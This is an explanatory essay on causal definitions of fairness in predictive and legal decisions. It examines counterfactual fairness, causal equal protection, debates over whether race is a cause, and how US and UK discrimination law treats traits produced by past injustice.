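The lottery makes the interventional risks equal and brings the false positive rates close together, but the system now detects far fewer offenders, 120 of the 340 instead of 210. It also flags fewer innocent people, 280 instead of 490, though other methods could achieve that improvement too.

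The lottery also gives innocent poor people in the majority a new complaint. They are certain to be flagged, while equally poor members of the minority have a 40% chance, so with the same income they would have been safer in the minority. The principle permits this because it compares average risks, and the majority's smaller share of poor members offsets the higher risk those members face.

Equal risk alone doesn't make a system acceptable. A court that convicted people by tossing a coin would satisfy the principle. So would the original system if it also flagged 37.5% of the majority members without a low income, which would raise the majority's risk to 50%. The risk also needs a separate limit, such as the right to "due protection" that Di Bello and O'Neil also defend. This is the right not to face a risk of mistaken conviction that the state could reduce at a reasonable cost.

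### Innocence, race and the loss of predictors

One difficulty is that the 50% risk describes an imaginary population in which even the people who would have offended are innocent. The people who complain about wrongful convictions are innocent without any intervention, and they belong to the minority's 800 innocent members, of whom 350, or 44%, have a low income. Di Bello and colleagues described the principle in their 2023 paper as counterfactual fairness "conditional on the target variable", which suggests looking at people who are in fact innocent. In this example, that version gives the same figures as the false positive rates, 44% and 16%. Satisfying it would require flagging about 37% of the low-income minority members instead of 40%.

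Intervening has the advantage of separating how a system treats people from how they came to be innocent. Poor people are more likely to offend, so the innocent members of a group are on average richer than the group as a whole. If the link between poverty and crime changed while incomes stayed the same and the system flagged the same people, the false positive rates would change but the interventional risks would not. But the separation also makes the interventional risk harder to explain to an innocent defendant, who wants to know how the system treats people who really are innocent.

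The choice of version makes little difference in this example, because both show a much higher risk for the minority. The intervention on the group matters more. It lets the rule about youth pass in the two counties, even though the rule's false positive rates differ for Christians and Muslims.

Another difficulty is that a court may have to consider race to comply with the principle. To give the right weight to eyewitnesses in a segregated city, jurors have to know whether the defendant is Black. Di Bello and colleagues accept this, since their principle rules out unequal risks and not every influence of race on a verdict. The principle does not settle whether the law allows such a correction.

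They suggest, tentatively, that the correction sacrifices more accuracy for predictive evidence than for diagnostic evidence. In the segregated city, an identification of a Black defendant is weaker evidence, so giving it less weight makes the verdict more accurate. A low income, by contrast, is equally good evidence in both groups, because 30% of poor people in each group offend. A court that gave it less weight for minority defendants would be misjudging the evidence for the sake of fairness. This contrast seems right, but the example with the thresholds shows that even diagnostic evidence may not produce equal risks when jurors weigh it accurately. A court might then have to give up some accuracy there too.

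The principle would also exclude much predictive evidence. Race and sex influence income, education, employment, neighbourhood and criminal record, and can even influence motives. If discrimination has left more members of a minority in debt, more innocent members will have a financial motive for robbery. Di Bello and O'Neil defend motive evidence because anyone might turn out to have a motive, but that doesn't make the risk of mistaken conviction equal, and weighing the evidence correctly may not do so either.

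Under a strict reading, even a tiny difference in risk violates the principle. Di Bello and colleagues (2023) soften this by treating a violation as one reason against a system, which people must weigh against the loss of accuracy and other consequences. In a criminal trial, that reason will often be decisive, because a court that ignores income can still look for fingerprints and witnesses.

### Forecasts and present dispositions

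A judge deciding on bail has only predictive evidence, because a crime that the defendant might commit next month can't have left traces yet. Di Bello and colleagues suggest in their paper on profiling that people object less to profiles in this setting because the judge is asking whether the defendant will commit any offence, not whether he committed a particular one. That may explain why a profile is relevant to bail, but it doesn't make the risks equal.

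Causal equal protection becomes much stricter when one applies it to forecasts. Preventing a crime next month can't change the score that a defendant receives today. Setting Y to 0 therefore has no effect on C, and the formula reduces to

P(C = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(C = 1 | do(A = 0))

This requires that race have no net influence on who gets a high score. The principle was reasonable for trials because it made an exception for influence through the outcome, but that exception no longer applies to anything. As with counterfactual fairness, even a perfect forecaster would violate this requirement if discrimination had made members of a minority more likely to offend, although it would never flag anyone who wasn't going to commit a crime.

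One way to restore the exception is to replace the future outcome with a present disposition that helps to cause it. Doctors do something similar when they scan for a tumour that may cause death next year. The tumour shows up on the scan today, so the scan is diagnostic evidence of the tumour and predictive evidence of death. If pollution in a segregated neighbourhood causes tumours in more members of a minority, the scan will flag more people in that group, but it need not make more mistakes about those who are healthy.

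The same could be true of a test for violent tendencies, like the personality test in Eidelson's example. Suppose 20% of a minority and 10% of the majority have such tendencies, and the test flags 90% of the people who have them and 5% of those who don't. It will flag 22% of the minority and 13.5% of the majority. The test violates causal equal protection if Y is future violence, because the minority's risk of being flagged is higher whatever happens later, but satisfies it if Y is the present tendency, because someone without the tendency has a 5% risk in either group.

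This seems a sensible extension when the disposition is a real condition that people can check independently, as doctors can check for a tumour by operating. A tendency to violence is harder to verify. The obvious evidence is later violence, but a violent person may never be provoked, and a normally peaceful person may act violently under extreme pressure. Researchers would also need to know that the test was equally reliable in both groups, which they could not learn from arrest records if police treated the groups differently.

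The extension can also be abused. A lender could say that it was estimating a present capacity to repay instead of a future default. Because income is part of that capacity, the lender could treat a low income as the outcome itself rather than a cause of it. Any influence of race on income would then count as influence through the outcome, and the principle would not rule out the use of income in Darnell's mortgage decision. A forecaster could make almost any predictor pass in the same way by describing the disposition broadly enough.

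To prevent this, the disposition would have to be more than the circumstances that make the outcome likely, and the evidence for it would have to be one of its effects. Outbursts of anger might meet this condition as evidence of a violent temper. A poor childhood would not, even if it had helped cause the temper, because the temper didn't produce the childhood. Many of the factors that judges consider in bail decisions, such as age and employment, would also fail, since they are at most partly effects of a disposition to offend.

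## Whether race and sex are causes, and how history can be known

Causal equal protection and counterfactual fairness both depend on what would happen if someone intervened to change a person's race, which nobody can do. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that this alone is not a serious problem. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but it is clear what such an experiment would look like. The important question is whether one can reason about a change in a person's race separately from changes in everything else about them.

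Some scholars think causal models of discrimination fail because they rest on a mistaken idea of what race is. Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, makes this argument in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* and says the debate about the models' practical limits misses the point.

### Parts of a category and effects of it

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument with the Berkeley admissions dispute. The usual causal graph has a single point for sex, with one arrow to department choice and another to admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, a researcher changes sex while holding department choice fixed. This is legitimate only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one can change without disturbing the others, a property known as modularity.

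Modularity implies that sex is separate from career goals and choice of department, and causes both. If a researcher deletes the arrow from sex to department, sex itself and its other effects must stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree. They think part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people see mathematics as a subject for men and steer women elsewhere. Such facts help make up the category, so they aren't separate effects of it.

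In a causal relation, the cause and its effect exist separately, and the cause comes first, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. A constitutive relation connects a thing with whatever makes it the kind of thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, but they don't cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxyl radical, which is a different substance and behaves differently.

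Their main example is a graph with arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ. If the graph were modular, one could make all Catholics attend a Saturday synagogue service instead of Mass without changing what Catholicism is. That seems absurd, because the Mass and the belief are part of Catholicism.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the innocent defendant's complaint against the court that relies on income and childhood violence. The complaint was that the same person would have been safer outside the minority. If poverty and segregation are part of what minority status is in that society, "the same person with another race" has no clear meaning, and a direct influence of race can't be separated from an indirect influence through income. This doesn't vindicate the court, because by counting poverty against defendants it may be acting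 on part of their minority status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that acting on part of a category is not always wrong, and that a moral theory has to determine when it is.

They also argue that discrimination would not be a distinctive wrong if sex were merely a physical trait. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it's not like rejecting women. The two would be more alike if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a lower type.

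The earlobe example shows that social arrangements explain why sex discrimination matters, but it doesn't show that these arrangements are part of sex. A thing can matter because of its effects without consisting of them. For example, health officials care about smoking because it causes cancer, but cancer is not part of smoking.

The argument is also weaker when applied to one person than to a whole category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a woman who rejects the Pope and hasn't attended Mass since she was six can still be Catholic, but they answer that such individuals matter to a causal model only as evidence of how the category works in general. That may be true for a researcher, but a convicted defendant is asking about one person's life in society as it is.

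Even so, it can be unclear which traits should change along with the protected characteristic. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. A woman attracted to men would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex but lead to opposite conclusions.

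### Perceived race and bundles of traits

Greiner and Rubin propose studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. An experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan fits this approach. They sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names, and the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The experiment changed only what employers read, so interpreting it doesn't require imagining an applicant living a different life.

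This reply defends the earlier claims about direct influence. The jury that convicts Black defendants more readily on the same evidence is responding to perceived race, as Hans was responding to perceived sex when he rejected Andrea. But the reply doesn't defend the claim about the court that relies on income, because that court never considers race. Weinberger similarly argues that an employer's perception of an applicant today cannot explain why she lacks qualifications that earlier discrimination kept her from getting.

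Mossé and colleagues think that this reply does not solve the problem, since perceiving someone's race is bound up with how one perceives their name or education. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, without denying that researchers can test for discrimination, that any such test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, which researchers rarely defend.

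Weinberger prefers to treat the name on a résumé as a signal of race. On this view, the résumé experiment reveals race discrimination because employers learn about race from the name. Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if names, universities and neighbourhoods are all signals of race and not parts of it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

Sen and Wasow accept that race has many parts and compare it to a bundle of sticks. A researcher can change one part, such as a name or a neighbourhood, and measure the effect. But it was already meaningful to ask how income affects a verdict, and their account leaves open whether changing one part amounts to changing race.

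Mossé and colleagues answer with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade, say from crimson to cyan, yet the bird pecks because the object is red. Colour belongs in a coarse model and shade in a separate, detailed one, and modularity has to hold only within each model. Race could likewise be a coarse description of many detailed traits and still be a cause.

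This works for the bird because every change from red to blue has the same effect on its pecking. With race, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé might affect employers differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If the effects vary widely, there is no single effect of race, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) shows how much this decision can matter. Suppose a prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in a poor neighbourhood and 30% of people arrested elsewhere, whatever their race. The poor neighbourhood accounts for 70% of Black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees. If we compare Black and white people arrested in the same place, race has no effect. If we let the place vary with race, the prosecutor charges 51% of Black arrestees and 36% of white arrestees, a difference of 15 percentage points.

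Leavitt regards both figures as effects of race on the prosecutor's decisions. Descent, real or presumed, determines who counts as Black or white, so a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. Which figure to use therefore depends on what one wants to know. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters showed no clear preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were equal, but a preference appeared when those traits varied with ethnicity.

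This defends the claim that the court treats typical minority defendants worse than typical majority defendants. It doesn't show that any defendant would have had a higher income, because it compares how a decision-maker responds to two different people.

Leavitt's approach can also bring back a problem that the causal tests had solved. In the county where the court flags young people, Christians tend to be younger than Muslims. If the researcher lets age vary with religion, religion has an effect on whom the court flags, although converting wouldn't change anyone's age. The researcher can instead hold age fixed, which makes the effect zero. But to justify holding age fixed while letting income vary, the researcher would have to rely on a judgment about the two traits, such as that discrimination lowered the incomes.

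### Changing the structure or naming the injustice

Another reply leaves race out of the graph and changes how the other variables are connected. Malinsky's *Intervening on structure* (2018) interprets claims about large social features, such as patriarchy, as claims about what would happen in a system with a different causal structure. Suppose employers pay majority workers $2,000 a year for each point on a skills test but minority workers only $1,700. A minority worker with 20 points earns $34,000. At the $2,000 rate, she would earn $40,000, and we can calculate this without changing her race.

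Di Bello and colleagues briefly sketch a version of causal equal protection along these lines. Evidence E influences both the outcome Y and the classification C, and the strength of a causal link, α, represents the group characteristic. The test requires that

P(C = 1 | do(α = x), do(Y = 0)) = P(C = 1 | do(α = x′), do(Y = 0))

As an example of α, they give the link from the evidence to the outcome, such as how strongly poverty leads to crime. With that choice, every court passes the test, because setting Y to 0 deletes every arrow into the outcome, including this one, so its strength can't affect the verdict. The test needs a link that affects who is poor, such as the rate of pay. It can then be used to defend the claim that the court exposes innocent minority defendants to a higher risk.

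Mossé and colleagues distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One question is whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult. The other is whether they would let her watch it if society had different norms about childhood. Mossé and colleagues think both questions are causal and that discrimination could be defined in terms of either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's interest in how a category might change is closer to the question about norms.

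The simplest reply is to ask whether an injustice caused the trait, without treating race as the cause. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes a similar shift in public health, from studying the effects of race to studying those of racism. It warns that mistaking race for the root cause of a disparity can lead to ineffective policies.

An employer's refusal to interview Darnell is an event, like throwing a rock. We can ask what he would earn if employers had interviewed him, and we don't have to ask who he would be if he were of another race. Calling the refusal racial discrimination requires a claim about why the employers refused, but it is enough that they refused because of how they perceived his race.

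This saves Hellman's principle against compounding injustice, which requires only that an injustice caused the trait. It also saves Loi and colleagues' test, since they ask whether evidence would still have probative value without segregation or disinvestment. Eidelson's account of patterned inequality does not require race to be a cause.

If only injustices count as relevant causes, the racial group that earns less because of its way of life loses its complaint about the history of its income. The reply is also less precise when the injustice is a widespread practice such as segregation. A city without segregation could have developed in many ways, and some residents would be richer in one version than in another.

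### Two histories behind the same records

Even if it makes sense to ask what caused a trait, the available records may not contain the answer. Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 minority and 1,000 majority applicants in a city where jobs are scarcer on the east side than on the west side.

| | Live in the east | Low income, east | Low income, west | Low income overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 600 | 300 of 600 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 380 (38%) |
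| Majority | 200 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 260 (26%) |

At least two histories fit these figures. In one, landlords in the west refused to rent to members of the minority. In another, landlords treated everyone alike, but most minority families came from a region whose people migrated late, when only the east had empty housing.

```
Segregation:   race --> neighbourhood --> income

Migration:     race <-- family's migration --> neighbourhood --> income
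```

The lender refuses everyone with a low income. If the segregation graph is right, changing a person's race from minority to majority lowers their risk of refusal from 38% to 26%, so the rule fails counterfactual fairness. If the migration graph is right, changing their race doesn't affect where they live. Since 40% of all applicants live in the east, the risk is 32% whichever race we set, and the rule passes. The objection from compounding injustice also applies to the rule if the segregation graph is right, but not if the migration graph is right and nobody wronged the late arrivals in some other way.

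More records of race, neighbourhood and income would not distinguish the two histories, because both graphs predict the same frequencies. The migration graph contains an unmeasured confounder, a common cause that the lender hasn't recorded. Recording when each family arrived could help. If minority and majority families who arrived in the same year still ended up on different sides of the city, the migration graph would be at least incomplete. Most of the useful evidence would come from outside the lender's files, such as old rental advertisements or testimony about landlords.

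Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, show that conclusions can depend on which procedure software uses to infer the causal graph. They applied three standard procedures, PC, GES and FCI, to the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year along with their education, occupation and other traits. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES also found a direct arrow from sex but no path from race. FCI found only one fully directed path from the characteristics they examined, and it started from marital status.

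PC and GES normally assume that the data contain every common cause of the recorded variables, while FCI allows for hidden ones and so leaves more arrows undecided. Zanna and colleagues are concerned that an auditor could run GES alone and report that race does not affect salary, though they don't claim that the three graphs are equally believable. The result would show only that GES found no path from race to salary in these data, which contain no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schools.

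They call the weight that institutions give to a causal explanation its "causal authority", and argue that it should not exceed what the evidence supports. They propose that auditors fill in a "Causal Card" for each claim about fairness. The card records the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions that could change the result, whether the claim is stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and what the institution decided to do. For the lender, the claim that race influences income would be unresolved until somebody found out more about the landlords.

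This would make it harder to hide a convenient assumption, but it leaves much to the judgment of the people who fill in the card. Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for which graphs are plausible enough to include, and they haven't tested the cards in practice. They also warn that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty to justify delaying a remedy. For example, a lender that didn't want to change its rule could keep adding graphs until every claim was unresolved.

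### From a group's history to one person's

Even the right causal graph may not show what would have happened to a particular person. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. Correcting his average for the effect of race requires identifying his white counterpart, Greg. If Greg attends the same school, the correction might use that school's average gap between Black and white students, which gives Greg a 3.9. If Greg attends a mostly white school nearby, the correction might use the national gap, which gives him a 3.82. An employer who requires 3.85 would call back the first Greg but not the second. Both gaps are real, and no further fact about causes determines which one to apply to Jamal.

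The article concludes that judgments about fairness should guide the choice of causal model, not the other way round. It suggests starting with the results that a racially just procedure would produce. That may be good advice for a school system, but Jamal can't use it to find out whether discrimination lowered his own grades.

We can agree on the average effect of segregation without knowing what it did to each person. Suppose the segregation graph is right. Of the 1,000 minority applicants, 380 have low incomes, and 260 would have had low incomes if landlords had treated them like the majority, a difference of 120. If segregation never made anyone richer, it made exactly 120 of these 380 people poor, or 32%. If it made some people richer, for example by placing them near an unusual job opening, it must have made more than 120 others poor to produce the same difference.

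An applicant's address helps show whether segregation caused her low income. If segregation only moved people from west to east and never made anyone richer, none of the 80 poor minority applicants in the west owe their low income to it. All 120 victims are then among the 300 in the east, so each applicant there has a 40% chance of being a victim. A landlord's letter refusing to rent to one of them would raise that chance for her, but few people keep such letters for decades, and many victims never learn why a landlord turned them down.

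Hellman thinks such uncertainty weakens the reason not to refuse an applicant but doesn't remove it, and the same applies to uncertainty about the graph. If the lender considers the segregation graph 75% likely and the migration graph 25% likely, the chance that refusing a poor minority applicant from the east would compound an injustice is 75% of 40%, or 30%. The reason not to refuse her shrinks roughly in proportion.

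This is compatible with the advice of Zanna and colleagues. The lender should not announce that segregation made her poor, but it can consider that possibility when deciding on the loan. However, the 75% figure has to come from historical evidence, because the lender's records fit both graphs equally well. Someone who thinks the landlords are more likely to be innocent will get a weaker reason from the same records.

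Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes a different standard for a state that uses sex to predict another trait. If an earlier injustice is the likely explanation for the correlation, courts should presume that the state may not use sex to make the prediction. The standard concerns why a correlation exists in a population, so courts can apply it without reconstructing anyone's life. But it depends on a threshold. If "likely" means more than 50%, a small change in the historical evidence could decide whether the presumption applies, whereas the strength of a reason would change only slightly.

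For the lender, requiring proof from each applicant would matter much more than the choice between these standards. If the segregation graph is right, about 120 of the 300 poor minority applicants in the east are victims. A lender that considered the injustice only when an applicant could prove her own history would disregard it for nearly all of them.

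## How discrimination law treats unjustly caused traits

Discrimination law in the United States and Britain largely avoids reconstructing each person's history, because a claimant can challenge a rule that disadvantages her group without showing why the group does worse under it. But this also limits what the law can do about unjustly caused traits. Courts often don't have to determine whether injustice produced a trait, and when they do, the finding rarely decides the case.

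### Two kinds of claim

British and European lawyers use the term direct discrimination for what US lawyers call disparate treatment. A common test is whether the result would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. Mossé and colleagues note that this idea appears throughout social science, computer science and US law, but that it is hard to state precisely.

Read literally, the test makes the refusal in the earlier loan example disparate treatment, because the applicant would have earned more as a member of the majority and would then have got the loan. Courts instead ask whether the lender would have refused a majority applicant with the same income. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a property appraiser who takes a neighbourhood's schools into account. One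 could not say that the appraiser acted because of race, even though segregation may have shaped the schools.

British law makes an exception for a criterion that coincides exactly with a protected characteristic, and treats its use as direct discrimination. A council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) cites this as direct discrimination, because pension age was a proxy for sex. Income is not an exact proxy, since many members of every group earn little.

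A complaint about income therefore has to be brought as a disparate-impact claim, or as indirect discrimination in Britain. *Fair Housing Act* (2015), a short summary of the *Inclusive Communities* ruling, describes such a claim as one where a neutral policy disproportionately harms minorities and, even if the policy has a legitimate rationale, a less discriminatory one would work as well. Courts usually divide this into three steps, each with its own causal question.

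| Step | Causal question | For a lender that refuses low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Does the practice cause the group's worse results? | Would the gap in refusals shrink without the income rule? |
| Justification | Does the practice serve a legitimate aim? | Would more borrowers default without the rule? |
| Alternative | Would another practice serve the aim as well, with less disparity? | Would records of rent payments predict default as well and exclude fewer minority applicants? |

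All of these questions concern what would happen if the lender changed its practice, not what would have happened if landlords, schools or other employers had behaved justly. In the city with two possible histories, the gap in refusals would disappear without the income rule, whether segregation or late migration had put more minority families in the poorer part of town. The claimant can therefore prove the disparity under either history, which isn't true of a violation of counterfactual fairness.

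Sometimes the justification step requires only a correlation. Under US guidelines from 1970, employers needed data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important elements of the work. A trait whose predictive power came entirely from injustice could meet that standard.

### Literacy tests after segregated schools

The origin of a trait decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gaston County v. United States* (1969). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended literacy tests in places where fewer than half of the adults had registered or voted in 1964. To reinstate its test, a county had to prove that for five years the test had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying anyone the vote because of race. Gaston County, North Carolina, said it had run a fair registration in 1962, and the Court accepted this.

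The federal government replied by citing the history of the county's schools. About 45% of the adults had been of school age between 1908 and 1929, when Black teachers earned between 20% and 50% of what white teachers earned. In 1919, 98% of the white teachers but only 5% of the Black teachers qualified for a regular certificate. The others held a permit that, according to the state, allowed them to teach only until someone competent could replace them.

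The Court inferred that, because of these schools, fewer Black adults could pass the test, so even a fairly run test would perpetuate the inequality. In Hellman's terms, this injustice leaves the data accurate. Even if the test measured literacy perfectly, its accuracy was not a defence.

Under the Court's ruling, a county with segregated schools could still win by showing that they had had no appreciable effect on adults' ability to pass the literacy test. Gaston County's only evidence of this was the testimony of a Black high school principal, who said that the local schools could have taught any child to read well enough to pass. The trial court was not persuaded, partly because he had arrived in 1932, when almost half of the county's Black adults were already past school age.

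But the government did not have to show that any particular voter had failed because of a particular school. The Court also thought it did not matter if some adults had attended segregated schools elsewhere, so the county need not have committed all of the injustice itself. The Court left open what would happen if no government was responsible for the difference in literacy, as might be true if most of the adults who failed had grown up abroad.

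### Diplomas and aptitude tests

The same schools played a smaller part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact in U.S. employment law. Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River power station only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the other operating departments. When the company ended this policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of the Labor Department. It later let existing employees pass two aptitude tests instead.

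In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates but 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The Court traced the difference to race. Citing *Gaston County*, it noted that the employees had received an inferior education in segregated schools.

In Griggs v. Duke Power, the Supreme Court said that the Civil Rights Act does not entitle people to a job simply because they have suffered discrimination. Duke Power still lost, because it had not shown that diplomas or test scores were related to the work. White employees without diplomas were performing well, and over about 16 months they made up nearly the same share of promoted white workers as of all white workers. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school, but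 its good intentions did not excuse the requirements.

If Duke Power had shown that workers who passed the tests made half as many dangerous mistakes, it could probably have kept the tests, even though the schools would have been just as bad and the scores just as unequal. Showing that people who can read make better-informed voters would not have helped Gaston County under the Voting Rights Act.

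### Seniority

Hellman took the idea of compounding injustice from *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States* (1969), a Fifth Circuit appeals court decision about a paper mill in Bogalusa, Louisiana, with about 950 white and 250 Black workers. Until 1964, the mill had separate job ladders for each race. It gave each vacancy to whoever had spent longest in the job just below. In 1966 it merged the ladders, mostly by attaching the Black ones to the bottom of the white ones, and kept the promotion rule.

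Suppose a Black worker joined the mill in 1950 and a white worker joined in 1960. By 1968 both hold the same job, which the white worker has had for five years and the Black worker for one. The Black worker has less time in the job only because the company used to reserve it for white people. The mill's rule counts time in the job, so the white worker gets the promotion. If the rule counted all years at the mill, the Black worker would get it, with 18 years to the white worker's eight.

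The company argued that it had done enough by ending open discrimination. The judges disagreed, but they also refused to undo all the effects of that discrimination, which would have meant taking jobs away from white workers. They ordered the mill to fill future vacancies by total years at the mill whenever Black workers hired under the old system were competing. Workers still had to move up one job at a time, and the company could refuse to promote anyone who couldn't do the work.

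The court contrasted the mill's promotion rule with a requirement that secretaries know how to type. An employer could insist on typing because the job requires it, even if poor segregated schools had kept Black applicants from learning. The mill did not need its rule, and the defendants' own expert admitted that other systems would be safe and efficient. So even under the case behind Hellman's principle, an employer could reject Aliyah, the applicant from the underfunded school, if the job required the skills she lacked.

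The judges also refused to credit newly hired Black workers with years they had not worked. The longer-serving workers' years were on record, but nobody could know whether the mill had ever turned the new workers away, or how long they would have stayed if it had hired them earlier.

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) took away most of this protection. The Court considered a Black driver who was qualified for long-distance routes in 1958 but had to drive in the city because of his race. When he transferred to long-distance driving in 1971, he lost his seniority, so for the rest of his career he would rank below every white long-distance driver hired between 1958 and 1970.

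The Court agreed that this perpetuated discrimination and would seem to violate the rule in *Griggs*. But section 703(h) of the Civil Rights Act protects "bona fide" seniority systems that do not result from an intention to discriminate. The Court read the section as protecting a neutral system even if it carries forward discrimination from before the Act. People who suffered discrimination after the Act took effect could still receive backdated seniority as an individual remedy. In *American Tobacco v. Patterson* (1982), the Court overturned a ruling that had limited the exemption to seniority systems that existed when the Act took effect.

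*Teamsters* involved little dispute about what had caused the driver's low seniority. He lost because Congress had decided to protect the rights other workers had already earned. A court may therefore have to allow the use of a trait even when it knows exactly how an injustice produced that trait.

### What a claimant has to explain

Causation was harder to establish in *Inclusive Communities*, which concerned tax credits that a Texas agency awarded for low-income housing. A non-profit group complained that the agency approved too many projects in poor Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it required "robust causality", meaning that the claimant must identify a policy and show that it causes the disparity. A single decision about where to build may not count as a policy, and if federal law gave the agency little choice,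 its policy may not have caused the disparity.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained that this protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". The phrase is more sensibly read as referring to disparities in who gets the house, job or loan than to disparities in applicants' incomes. A lender's income rule does create a disparity in refusals, whoever is to blame for the incomes. The lender might argue that it did not create the low incomes of minority applicants, but Duke Power lost even though it hadn't run the segregated schools.

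Congress has also exempted some traits from disparate-impact claims. Since 1988, the Fair Housing Act has allowed landlords to turn away people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. The Supreme Court noted that because some criminal convictions correlate with race and sex, this exemption protects landlords from such claims. A rejected tenant cannot overcome the exemption by showing that uneven policing produced the correlation.

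In *Essop*, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why their group does worse. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. Minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or older passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why, and the Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the claimants had to establish the reason and show that they had failed because of it.

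According to the UK Supreme Court, direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the treatment, while indirect discrimination requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage. The reason a practice puts one group at a greater disadvantage could be biological, like height, or social, like the expectation that women will look after children. That reason need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. In this respect the law is closer to Eidelson's concern with patterns of inequality than to Hellman's concern with past injustice.

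The Home Office objected that people who had failed for unrelated reasons could benefit from the claim. Suppose 74% of white candidates and about 30% of minority candidates pass. Of 100 minority candidates, about 70 fail, although only 26 would have failed at the white rate. Nobody can say which of the 70 would otherwise have passed. The Court answered that the employer may show that a particular candidate failed for some other reason, such as turning up late. Each candidate must have suffered the disadvantage, but doesn't have to explain what caused it.

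The same judgment decided the claim of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain. Before 2002, the Prison Service employed no salaried Muslim chaplains because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners. Pay rose with length of service, so in 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. The Court of Appeal had found no discrimination, reasoning that Muslim chaplains started later because of lower demand, not because of anything peculiar to Muslims. The Supreme Court held that the pay scale still put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, so the Prison Service had to justify it. Mr Naeem lost because an employment tribunal had already found the scale justified during the Prison Service's move to a shorter one.

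### Enforcement since April 2025

The US federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to eliminate its use as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules barring organisations that receive federal money from using practices with an unjustified disparate impact.

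An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and private claimants can still rely on that law and on *Inclusive Communities*. States also have their own rules, such as California's regulations on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development first issued disparate-impact regulations in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act*. In 2019 it proposed to shield predictive algorithms that used neither protected characteristics nor close substitutes for them. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, objects that removing these variables does little to ensure that an algorithm is unbiased, as the red-car example illustrated. The department dropped the proposal in 2020,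 saying that it was too early to address algorithms more directly. In January 2026 it proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations altogether.

Claims about credit are more vulnerable to a change of government because they depend more on regulations than on the statute's wording. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact.

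The best-known lawsuit over hiring algorithms, *Mobley v. Workday*, is a private one. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The applicants have to show that the software reduces older people's chances, but they don't have to explain why older people more often have the traits it marks down.

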